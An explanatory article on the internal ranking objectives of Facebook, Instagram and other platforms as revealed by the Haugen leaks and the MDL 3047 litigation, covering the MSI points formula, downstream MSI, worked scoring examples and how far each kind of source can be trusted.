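# Internal ranking objectives revealed by whistleblowers and litigation discovery

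## How a ranking objective works and how the documents became public

A social media feed is a list of posts or videos that a company's software orders separately for each user. The software scores every item it might show, and the feed's ranking objective is the quantity that engineers have set the software to maximize. Companies long described their objectives only in general terms. Since 2021, leaked files and court exhibits have made public the numbers inside several of the scoring formulas, targets that managers had to meet, and much internal argument about both.

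The general design of ranking systems was never much of a secret. Engineers from the large platforms present their systems at academic and industry conferences, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out, but the details that interest engineers differ somewhat from those that matter to users. Meta's current description, *Facebook Feed AI system*, names predictions such as how likely a user is to scroll past a post, but gives no weights. X is partly an exception, because it published its engagement formula, including the weights, in 2023, when it was called Twitter. According to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, it released the code of a new system on January 20, 2026. For the other large platforms, most of what outsiders know about actual weights and goals comes from documents the companies did not choose to release.

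### From candidate posts to a score

*How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, by three Facebook managers (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), describes the process for an imaginary user, Juan. When Juan opens the app, the software gathers everything that friends, groups and Pages have shared with him since his last login. It adds older posts he never reached, and posts he has already seen that have since started a conversation among his friends. These come to more than a thousand candidates per user. Integrity checks then determine whether any measures against problem content apply to them. A lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500, larger neural networks score those, and a last pass enforces some variety so that Juan does not get one video after another. On YouTube, almost any video is a possible candidate, so the first cut must remove far more.

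In the main scoring step, models estimate the chance that Juan will like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. These estimates are the predicted engagement, and they can disagree. Juan may be likelier to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, yet likelier to comment on the article. A feed needs a single order, so somebody has to decide how many likes a comment is worth. The usual solution is a weighted sum, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, give for Instagram's main feed:

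score(c) = Σⱼ wⱼ × pⱼ(c)

Here c is one candidate post and j runs over the kinds of action that the models predict. pⱼ(c) is the predicted probability that this user will take action j if the app shows the post, and the weight wⱼ is the number of points the formula gives to that action. The formula multiplies each prediction by its weight, and the sign Σ means that the results are added up. Some predictions are amounts instead of probabilities, such as the expected number of seconds a user will spend on the post.

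Changing the weights alone can change which post ranks first, as some invented numbers show. Suppose Juan has a 20% chance of liking the running video and a 1% chance of commenting on it, while for the article the chances are 10% and 4%. If a like and a comment are worth one point each, the video scores 0.21 and the article 0.14, so the video ranks first. If a comment is worth five points, the video scores 0.25 and the article 0.30, so the article ranks first. The order flips once a comment is worth more than three and a third likes.

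Facebook's engineers chose the weights for meaningful social interactions (MSI), the company's count of reactions, comments, shares and messages, by hand, while Instagram's engineers tune theirs with online Bayesian optimisation. This method tries settings on live users and uses each result to pick the next setting. The search targets a small set of what Chen and colleagues call "north-star metrics". Because the formula is a configuration file rather than a trained model, a new term can go live within hours. The version that Facebook published in 2021, which Social Media Today reproduces, indexes the weights as well as the predictions, so a weight need not be the same for everyone.

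Real systems also depart from the plain sum. For one Instagram recommender, Facebook's *Designing a constrained exploration system* (2020) gives the score as the probability of a like, raised to the power of its weight, times the probability that the user will *not* tap "not interested", raised to the power of another weight. Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum, but it behaves slightly differently from a plain sum of probabilities, because a post that the user is nearly certain to reject scores close to zero however likely a like is. Systems also apply demotions, which cut an item's score after the main formula has run. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms and context-dependent changes to the weights. A leaked table of weights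 therefore shows the core of a ranking system but rarely all of it.

### The formula, the company goal and the launch test

People use the phrase "maximizes engagement" to mean different things about a platform. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop with 18 participants representing seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute, distinguishes four senses. From the lowest level to the highest, they concern the ranking formula, the metrics that decide whether a new feature launches, the goals a team pursues over six to twelve months, and the topline goals of a team or the whole company. The last two can be grouped together for most purposes, leaving three senses to distinguish.

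The ranking formula uses predictions to order items for one user at one moment. The company goal is a target for the whole product, such as the number of daily users or average minutes of use per day, and managers are responsible for it over months. The A/B test falls between the two. It gives a changed product to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest, typically for a week or two. Core metrics are the usage figures that a change is expected not to lower in such a test.

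One recent change to Instagram's feed involved three different measures: predicted sharing, sessions, and daily active users. Engineers added a term to the ranking formula that rewards a post when the viewer's predicted chance of sharing it outside Instagram is high for that viewer. The term launched in a bundle of changes that raised the number of sessions, meaning separate visits to the app, by 0.030%. The launch decision was based on sessions because Chen and colleagues regard them as the best available proxy for daily active users.

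The levels can also conflict. Instagram launched another term, which predicts whether a viewer will tap "See more" to ask for similar posts, even though it lowered time spent in the feed by 0.118%. It did so because the term raised a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. The formula still includes several time-spent predictions, so neither it nor this launch record is enough on its own to judge how much Instagram values time spent.

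The documents blur the levels because the same words appear at each. LinkedIn's feed scores long viewing of a post together with likes, comments and shares, and *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) lists time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares as the key figures in live tests. But the distinction matters for judging denials. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, has denied to Congress that increasing the time people spend on their feeds was ever the company's goal, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. A written target for average minutes would contradict him, but a formula that scores predicted seconds would not by itself do so.

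All three are proxy metrics, measurable stand-ins for something harder to measure. Lada and colleagues name Facebook's primary objective as long-term value for people, which can't be measured directly. Revenue and user satisfaction are no easier for software to use when it has to pick the next post, because nobody can trace how one choice affects them. A like, or the lack of one, is recorded within seconds, but a prediction of it reflects a lot besides the merits of the post. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking, so much of it reflects how freely that person likes posts. Facebook has also surveyed users about whether posts were worth their time and used the answers in weighing its predictions, which helps, although survey answers are proxies too.

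Company goals have the same problem on a larger scale. A count of daily users includes people who open the app every morning and wish they didn't. The count matters commercially because Meta must maintain or increase users and engagement to keep up its advertising revenue, according to testimony from its finance chief summarized in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

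Launch figures are proxies for effects that may take much longer to appear than the test lasts. One term in Instagram's ranking objective was launched after a test showed that it raised sessions by 0.066%. About eight weeks later, after engineers had retuned the weights around it, Chen and colleagues switched the term off for randomly chosen users. They could no longer find a significant effect on sessions, though the term still raised time in the feed by about 0.2%.

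Companies tolerate these proxies because ranking by them improves the figures they track. Several platforms told the workshop that users they had kept on a roughly chronological feed for months or years spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often. In a Facebook experiment from the leaked files, time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

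### How the documents got out

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, resigned in April 2021 and left in May with thousands of pages of internal documents, according to the news report *Whistleblower to Senate*. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them that September. Through the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, Haugen also filed disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that polices what companies tell investors. The filings therefore focused on statements to investors, accusing Facebook of "material misrepresentations and omissions" on subjects from political division to teenagers' mental health, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021). On October 5, Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee on consumer protection. Her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), argued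 that the public cannot judge how Facebook settles its conflicts of interest without seeing how the company really operates.

Congress received copies in which Haugen's lawyers had blacked out the names of users and junior employees. Most people use "the Facebook Papers" to mean these redacted copies. A consortium of 17 American news organizations worked from them, and a separate European group also had them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Just what are the 'Facebook Papers'?* (2021). In November 2021 a laboratory at Harvard received an anonymous delivery of about 20,000 images and more than 800 documents from the leak, dating from 2016 onward. GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive* describes the searchable archive that the laboratory opened to registered users in October 2023.

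Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had no direct knowledge of the topic. That objection bears on her opinions but hardly on documents that other employees wrote. Zuckerberg objected to how the documents were used. On an earnings call, he described a coordinated effort "to selectively use leaked documents to paint a false picture" (Vanian, 2021, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple*).

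Documents also became public through state governments. Fortune (2021) reported that some of Haugen's documents went to the attorneys general of California, Vermont, Tennessee, Massachusetts and Nebraska. Attorneys general can also demand company records under consumer-protection law, and what they find may become public in a later complaint. Occasionally this happens by accident, as when a failed redaction in Kentucky exposed passages about TikTok.

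The largest body of newer material comes from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and give sworn testimony. MDL 3047, in federal court in Oakland, California, is a multidistrict litigation, a procedure that puts similar cases from around the country before one judge for the stages before trial. It joins thousands of claims that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap harmed young people through the design of their products. The plaintiffs include families, hundreds of school districts and state attorneys general. Twenty-nine of the states are suing Meta, alleging that it deceived the public, engaged in unfair practices and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

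Los Angeles Superior Court has a parallel set of cases under state law, which began with an unnamed plaintiff's personal injury claim. As jury selection began in January 2026, The Markup's *'We're basically pushers'* reported that TikTok and Snap had just settled that first case, leaving Meta and Google as defendants.

Handing a document to an opponent does not make it public, and many exhibits entered the Oakland court file under seal and came out in stages. In late 2025, a plaintiffs' brief of more than 200 pages became public while the documents it quoted were still secret. Partly unsealed exhibits from all four companies followed on January 20, 2026. On June 29, 2026, the court ruled on a batch of sealing requests from both sides. At this stage of a case, a party needs "compelling reasons" to keep evidence secret, and the judge found many of the requests overbroad where they rested only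 on a document being "confidential" or "proprietary". She denied the requests for all material cited in her order, let the parties keep employees' names and other personal details sealed where they had agreed to, and left the remaining disputes for later.

### How far to trust each kind of document

A full exhibit is the best evidence of what a company knew or decided, because a reader can check its date and author and read any passage in context. Sworn testimony is the next best. Lying under oath is a crime, but witnesses testify years after the events, with lawyers beside them, and often only agree or disagree with someone else's wording. Zuckerberg, for example, answered yes when asked in a deposition whether Meta knew that "problematic use" was a real issue "for a meaningful portion of its users". This was a real concession, but it leaves open how many users make up a meaningful portion.

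A judge's summary ranks third. The judge has seen both sides' papers and cites each exhibit by number, but the June order ruled on Meta's request to end the case without a trial, which required the court to read the evidence in the light most favorable to the other side. The order therefore describes what a jury *could* find. A plaintiff's brief that quotes fragments ranks lower, since lawyers choose the fragments in order to win. A press account of files that the reader cannot see is the weakest source, however careful the reporter, because the reader cannot check it. Each grade depends on the form in which a document is available and can improve as courts and archives release more.

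A September 2020 chat between Meta employees reads differently when more of it is quoted. The Markup, reporting on the lawsuit, combined the lines "IG is a drug" and "We're basically pushers" and attributed them to one alarmed researcher. The exhibit list in The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026) quotes a little more of the exchange, and there the second line begins "Lol, I mean , all social media". That reads like a colleague's joking reply about the whole industry. The chat is still damaging, but while it is evidence of what some employees thought of the product, it doesn't show what the ranking formula computed.

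Selection is a problem even with complete documents. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that wants new legislation, lists dated presentations alongside heavily redacted, undated and draft ones. YouTube called a slide released in January 2026 "a cherry-picked view of a much larger safety framework". Not every omission helps the critics. When Gizmodo published 37 of Haugen's files on ranking, it left out two of the five notes in Facebook's series explaining the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information about the company. In "Is Ranking Good?", a 2018 presentation from the same batch, one employee argues that ranked feeds raise use but degrade friendship. Other employees disagreed in the comments, so even a full exhibit may record one side of an argument that the company never settled.

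The documents' dates matter as much, because Haugen's files stop in 2021 and platforms change their weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that Twitter had already updated its published weights once by the time the analysis appeared. Later documents may also omit more. Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, accused the company in Senate testimony of responding to public pressure by deliberately compromising its internal research (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). If he is right, the absence of a troubling finding from the newer files is weak evidence that the problem didn't exist.

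## Facebook's points formula for meaningful social interactions

On January 11, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would change their goal from helping users find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, explained the ranking change the same day in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). The software already took account of how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. It would now also predict which posts a user would want to discuss with friends, such as a request for advice or a news article that prompts discussion, and rank those posts higher.

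Facebook would rank posts from friends and family above public posts. Space in a feed is limited, so Pages, the accounts that publishers, businesses and celebrities use, would reach fewer people. Mosseri said that Pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach, while Pages that got friends talking would lose less. Publishers could therefore learn how to protect themselves even from the public announcement, although Mosseri added that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

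### Why Facebook changed the objective

Facebook publicly justified the change on the grounds of wellbeing. A month earlier, its *Hard Questions* (2017) had reviewed research on social media and wellbeing, and stressed how heavily health and happiness depend on relationships. Zuckerberg relied on the same research to argue that keeping in touch with people we care about can be good for us, while passively reading articles or watching videos may not be. He also presented the change as a sacrifice, since he expected "the time people spend on Facebook and some measures of engagement" to go down.

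Facebook's managers also wanted the new objective to bring comments back and get people posting again. The Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found this second reason in internal memos and training videos among Haugen's files. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, the company's term for what ordinary people write or photograph for their friends, had been falling for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. Employees feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect that the amount of video and other professional content was part of the problem.

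The two reasons are compatible, since contented users tend to stay. An employee in one training video gave both, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and adding, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But Facebook publicized the first reason far more than the second, so the change sounded like a sacrifice to outsiders even though managers were trying to stop a loss.

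Facebook's best answer to the charge that it was simply chasing engagement is that it expected the change to reduce time spent, and said so in advance. It is unclear whether time spent did fall as a result. In early 2018 Zuckerberg reported a fall of roughly 5%, or about 50 million hours a day, but WGBH (2018) explained that this figure covers the last quarter of 2017, before the January change, and that Zuckerberg attributed it to earlier steps such as showing fewer viral videos. For the period after January, Hagey and Horwitz report from internal memos that time on the platform declined as predicted. But Metz's CNN article, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, cites a November 2019 research note that lists time spent looking at News Feed among the figures MSI raised during 2018. Both accounts could be true, because News Feed is only one part of Facebook, but neither resolves the discrepancy.

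Less time spent on Facebook did not necessarily mean less revenue. Zuckerberg said in early 2018 that time spent interacting with people in News Feed was "more profitable" than time spent passively on video or news, because people will put up with ads to see something they care about. The 2019 note also listed revenue and the number of daily users among the gains.

The same note suggests that usage counted for more than well-being when the two reasons conflicted. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was "hurting" the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. According to the note, the company could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" of MSI plus "appropriate amounts of video". If passive video was bad for people, it is hard to see why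 it would have been better for them in the countries where daily use had suffered. In early 2019 the ranking team also judged MSI by its effect on usage, concluding that it was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

Haugen's lawyers argued in a complaint to the SEC that Zuckerberg had misled investors by announcing that Facebook would emphasize MSI over engagement, according to Gizmodo. MSI is itself a count of engagement, so anyone who took the announcement to mean that Facebook would stop pursuing engagement was misled. But Zuckerberg said only that *some* measures of engagement would fall. A Facebook spokeswoman quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Calls Devastating '60 Minutes' Whistleblower Segment 'Misleading'* said that the change improved users' experience by putting personal conversations ahead of public content.

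### What each interaction was worth

Facebook used a points formula to measure the new goal. The table gives the points that each interaction earned and the multipliers that Facebook then applied for how close the two people were. These are the launch values, listed in an internal note of December 21, 2017 as the final weights for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction or relationship | Value, first half of 2018 |
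|---|---|
| Like | 1 point |
| Emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad", "angry") | 5 points |
| Reshare without added text | 5 points |
| Reply to an invitation | 5 points |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 points |
| RSVP to an event | 30 points (Hagey and Horwitz) or 15 points (Metz) |
| Both people belong to the same group | multiply by 0.5 |
| The two people are strangers | multiply by 0.3 |

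The newspaper and television accounts differ only on the RSVP, and neither gives a multiplier for friends. If friends' interactions counted in full, a significant comment earned 30 points between friends and 9 between strangers, the same as nine likes from a friend.

Metz quotes Facebook's definition of "significant" as "at least 5+ unique tokens", tokens being roughly words, or a photo or video in the case of shares and messages. Facebook presumably chose the rule because writing five different words takes some effort, but the rule doesn't measure goodwill. "You are a complete idiot" is a significant comment, while "Congratulations!" is not. Shorter comments also earned points. Until September 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted for as much as 15 likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

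The points measure interactions that have already happened, so Facebook could add them up across the product and see whether the total was rising. A feed has to be put in order before anyone reacts, and for that the software used predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's analyst Arvind Narayanan pieced the ranking version together from Facebook's public descriptions and Haugen's files. In the notation of the weighted sum used for Instagram, it comes to this:

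MSI score = a × Σⱼ wⱼ × pⱼ

The added factor a adjusts for how close the user is to whoever posted the item. An outsider reconstructed this formula, and the real system made further changes to the order. But it shows how Facebook could use the same short list of numbers both as a company goal and as a ranking formula. Facebook could also use them to decide launches, since a leaked Facebook post refers to "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

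According to Narayanan, Facebook used the adjustment a to deliberately work against its own predictions. If people prefer their friends' posts, the models should learn that from behavior and predict more likes and comments on them without a multiplier. In his account, engineers added a preference for friends and family, even where it would reduce engagement somewhat in the short run, because they hoped for long-term satisfaction that the software could not measure. On this reading, the multiplier is the part of the formula closest to the public reason for the change.

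A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had counted in ranking before. That is true, and hand-set weights were older still. In 2010 Facebook ranked its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, in which engineers scored types of content, such as by putting photos above text. MSI applied the hand-set weights to users' reactions instead, so any kind of post could rise if the models predicted that it would draw enough comments.

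The table shows past weights, which Facebook revised several times. It had cut the reshare weight to 1.5 by the first half of 2020, and in 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Facebook also later reduced how much news people see. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) traced that reduction using more than five million posts from 40 news organizations.

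### How Facebook chose the numbers

The News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and wanted a working metric by the end of the year. According to the December note, the challenge was to use "rigorous research and science" to set the weight of a like against a comment "in a little over one month." The team combined surveys, records of user behavior, and experiments.

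Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries by monthly users and asked what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The main finding was that whom people interacted with mattered more to them than the type of interaction. The answers "helped validate" and "fine tune" what the data scientists had found, according to the note quoted by Metz. They also helped Facebook set the values for different relationships. Facebook also used surveys to work out how to build the scale.

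The finished weights fit poorly with the main finding. A significant comment earned 30 times as many points as a like, while an interaction between friends earned a little over three times as many as the same interaction between strangers, if the undisclosed multiplier for friends was one. Unless that multiplier was much higher, the type of interaction could change a score far more than the relationship could.

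Another finding was that many people put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still gave a bare reshare five times as many points as a like, and a reshare with enough added text thirty times as many.

Facebook scored a comment higher than a like at least partly because a comment did more to make its recipient post again. The company had run tests in which it gave some posts "a little more likes" and others "a little more comments". From the results, its data scientists predicted how many additional original posts people would write, given the likes, comments and reactions their earlier posts had received, and these predictions fed into the scale. Merrill and Oremus describe the same reasoning, reporting that Facebook had found that interaction from friends pushed users to post more.

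Facebook's internal reason for the change was the decline in posting, and that concern was built into the formula, which matters for the argument about motives. Extra posting is a reasonable proxy for meaning if people post more because a reply pleased them, but a poor one if a reply annoyed them and they want to answer it. As Metz describes them, the experiments varied the number of comments but not their content, so they could not distinguish between these cases.

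Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society made a related objection to the survey, that the note does not mention asking people about the content of their posts or of the comments they might leave on others' posts. The sample was large, at 69,000 respondents, so the weakness lies in what Facebook asked. In *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction in their own words. The meaningful ones were those with an emotional, informational or practical impact. A long comment might have a lot of impact or none, and no entry in the points table measures it.

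Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst thought a change this large needed "thousands of different ways of testing it", and doubted that one idea of Facebook suited every country. In Myanmar, he pointed out, people treated it more as a news service than as a place for friends. Facebook replied that a "significant amount of internal and external research" lay behind MSI and that it had tried the points scale at different strengths in three separate tests before launch. Those tests could measure short-term changes in the tested users' behavior, but not how publishers would behave once everybody's feed worked this way.

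### Five likes for one emoji

The five points for an emoji reaction were older than MSI. Facebook introduced the five reactions worldwide in February 2016, and at first it treated them the same as likes when choosing what to show people, according to Fortune's *Facebook Won’t Use New Emoticons to Target Users* (2016). A year later, the company said it was updating News Feed "to weigh reactions a little more than Likes", in a statement reproduced by Social Media Today. All reactions, including anger and love, would count equally, according to The Next Web's *Facebook now ranks your ❤️️’s above your ?’s* (2017).

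Merrill and Oremus found in Haugen's files that Facebook weighted a reaction as five likes in 2017. Their article doesn't give the month, so it is just possible that the public statement that reactions counted "a little more" than likes was accurate when made and that the weight rose soon afterwards. Otherwise, the statement greatly understated the weight.

Facebook said a reaction signals a stronger feeling than a tap because the user has to take the extra step of holding the button down and choosing one. Facebook also had a commercial reason to favor reactions. Merrill and Oremus found that it tended to set very high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt. Posts that attracted the new reactions then spread further, which gave anyone who wanted a large audience a reason to seek those reactions.

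Users left about 300 billion reactions in the first year, while likes reportedly came in at around 4 million a minute, or some 2.1 trillion a year. By rough arithmetic, reactions would have supplied about an eighth of the combined points at equal weights, but at five points each they supplied about two-fifths. Employees soon suspected that the extra weight would favor controversial posts, and the company's later research on the angry reaction bore this out.

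### Downstream MSI

The parts of the formula described so far predicted only what the person viewing the feed would do, but another part, downstream MSI, predicted what other people would do later. Hagey and Horwitz describe it as a boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or share as the posts passed down a chain of reshares. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated post from the leaked files, calls the relevant part "Downstream Share MSI" and treats it as a separate model, whose value engineers could remove from the ranking while leaving the rest in place.

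Take Juan, the imaginary user from Facebook's own explanation of News Feed, and a post that he might pass on:

1. The software estimates how likely Juan is to like the post, comment on it or reshare it. This is the ordinary predicted engagement.
2. The downstream model estimates how many comments and further reshares would follow among Juan's friends, their friends and so on, if Juan passed the post on.
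3. The software adds credit for those later interactions to the post's score in *Juan's* feed, so he is likelier to see it.
4. If Juan does reshare it, the software scores the new copy for each of his friends, and the same boost can apply again.

The published accounts don't include the model's equation, but a simple version shows why it favors long chains. Suppose that each new copy of a post draws m points of interaction from the people who see it and leads, on average, to r more copies. The total that follows from one reshare by Juan is then

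m + mr + mr² + … = m / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than one. Let m be 5 points. If one copy in ten leads to another (r = 0.1), Juan's reshare is worth about 5.6 points. If r is 0.5 it is worth 10, and if r is 0.8 it is worth 25. Every copy draws exactly the same response in all three cases. Only the willingness to pass the post on differs, and it changes the credit more than fourfold. Comments help such a post twice, once when Juan is likely to write one and again when people further along are.

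A photo of a friend's garden earns almost no points under this formula. Someone may love it but has no reason to share it with people who don't know the friend. An accusation against a politician can interest people who don't know who first posted it, and each reshare can start a new argument in the comments. The model could favor the accusation just by predicting replies and reshares accurately, without detecting anger or politics.

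It also rewarded posts for being reshared, though many survey respondents had placed a low value on reshares. The posts it promoted tended to be of lower quality. Cunningham and colleagues report that the link between high engagement and low quality was especially strong for posts with deep share chains or high predicted downstream engagement. Facebook removed the downstream boost from civic and health posts in the spring of 2020.

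### A quiet photo against a provocative post

This example shows how the parts of the formula combine, using invented probabilities and the weights from early 2018. Juan's feed has two candidate posts, a friend's photo of a walk by a lake and a stranger's public post calling everybody in Juan's home town lazy. The example assumes that a friend's multiplier is 1 and leaves out downstream MSI for now.

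| | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Public post: chance | Public post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 5% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 0.00 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2% | 0.60 | 12% | 3.60 |
| Sum | | | 1.15 | | 4.35 |
| Relationship multiplier | | | × 1 | | × 0.3 |
| **Score** | | | **1.15** | | **1.31** |

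The public post ranks first even though Juan is six times as likely to like the photo and the formula has cut the stranger's score by 70%. The post's 12% chance of drawing an irritated comment outweighs both.

If a significant comment earns 10 points instead of 30 and everything else stays the same, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75. The public post scores 0.3 × (0.05 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 1.20) = 0.59, so the photo ranks first. The order flips at a comment weight of about 20.

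The next example restores downstream MSI but keeps the lower comment weight. It assumes that a reshare by Juan would lead to 10 points of further interaction, as in the case above where r was 0.5. Juan has a 4% chance of resharing the public post, so its score rises by 0.04 × 10 = 0.40 to 0.99. The photo, which Juan won't reshare, stays at 0.75. The provocative public post ranks first again, even though comments now count for a third of what they did.

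That last step counts the downstream points in full because it assumes that the people replying would be Juan's friends answering Juan. If Facebook had applied the discount for strangers to these points too, the gain would have been only 0.12 and the photo would have stayed ahead, 0.75 to 0.71. Real probabilities are also far lower than the ones in this example, since users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. But dividing every probability in the example by the same number would shrink both scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

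## What Facebook's researchers found the formula rewarded

Before the new formula launched, Facebook employees worried that it would favor provocative posts over ordinary ones. In late 2017, as the company settled the points for MSI, one employee asked on an internal message board whether counting an emoji reaction as five likes would give the News Feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", as quoted by Nieman Lab (2021). The employee compared two imaginary posts. A post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, but a headline about Steve Bannon punching Hillary Clinton would draw angry faces and spread much further because each one counted as five likes. Colleagues conceded that this was possible, and said the company was already working hard not to promote engagement bait.

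At that point nobody had much evidence either way. Over the next three years Facebook collected a good deal of evidence, though its quality was uneven. It included measurements by the company's data scientists and complaints from publishers and politicians who depended on the feed for an audience.

### What publishers and political parties told Facebook

Facebook's surveys of its users gave mixed results. In the summer of 2018 its data scientists repeatedly asked people about their feeds, and many said the quality had fallen, according to Hagey and Horwitz. But Cunningham and colleagues cite two results from the leaked files that were more favorable. In a 2018 test that withheld the new ranking from some users, the ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people that year found no difference in general well-being between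 users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. These two results are better evidence of the change's effect on users than the feed surveys, because both compared people with and without it.

Neither could detect a change in what people *wrote* for Facebook, though. If a newspaper chose angrier headlines because of the new formula, users in both groups saw those headlines. Facebook had to learn about that effect largely from publishers and politicians.

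In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was going viral, which encouraged publishers to make more of it. His example was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", a BuzzFeed post with 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting attention. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

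Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018 from the previous six months. The traffic figures also fit poorly with the simple idea that the formula rewarded partisans, because the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% over the same period and ABC News only 12%. But Facebook had said that Pages in general would lose reach, so a publisher could have lost readers even if anger had become its best available strategy.

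Facebook checked part of the complaint. In a November 2018 memo that Metz describes, a researcher found that BuzzFeed links drew more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher then looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed. An angry comment thread could therefore benefit a publisher in two ways, by earning points in the ranking and by sending readers to its website. The researcher concluded that the financial incentives Facebook created did not appear to be "aligned with our mission". The finding is only a correlation, and a headline on a divisive subject might attract both clicks and hostile comments without one causing the other. Still, it supports Peretti's claim that publishers benefited from hostility.

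Political parties gave similar accounts. After a trip to the European Union, Facebook researchers wrote in a note dated April 1, 2019, that several parties had told them the 2018 change had made politics worse. The parties said engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had dropped sharply, so they were posting far more negative material. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

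These claims are self-reported, and a party that runs attack posts has an obvious interest in blaming somebody else for them. The researchers didn't name the Polish party, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure directly. The closest available check is an analysis of Polish parties' official pages by the analytics firm Sotrender, which Stars and Stripes (2021) reported. Sotrender found that negative posts were likelier to get large numbers of shares after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But the opposition party Civic Platform had apparently turned negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before MSI, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. The reward for negativity probably rose in Poland, but it is much less certain that the parties changed their behavior in response, although official pages are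 only part of what they publish.

American Republicans had a different complaint. In June 2018 Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's digital strategist in 2016, and senior party figures met Facebook executives. Parscale believed that "healthy" was a cover for reducing the spread of conservative video. Yet a 2022 study covered in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* found that engagement with local Republican parties' Facebook pages had risen significantly by the fall of 2018, with no such rise on Twitter. The researchers could not see the algorithm and did not claim to know the cause. Local party pages aren't national campaign videos, so Parscale may have been right about the videos. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat politicians' complaints about their reach as data.

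### Angry reactions and problem posts

In April 2019 a Facebook employee wrote of gathering evidence that political figures were using angry reactions as a weapon, though colleagues agreed that there wasn't much evidence yet. By November researchers had compared two sets of posts about health and "civic" subjects, Facebook's word for politics and public affairs. Posts with misinformation, toxicity, low-quality news or anti-vaccine material drew angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions more frequently than posts without them. Merrill and Oremus quote the phrase "much more frequent" for angry reactions, but the published accounts give no ratio.

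The researchers compared political posts with other political posts, which matters because politics probably makes people angrier than holiday photos do, whether or not the posts are true. The result does not mean that most posts that make people angry are false. One Facebook employee defended anger as a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt regimes might need posts that provoke it.

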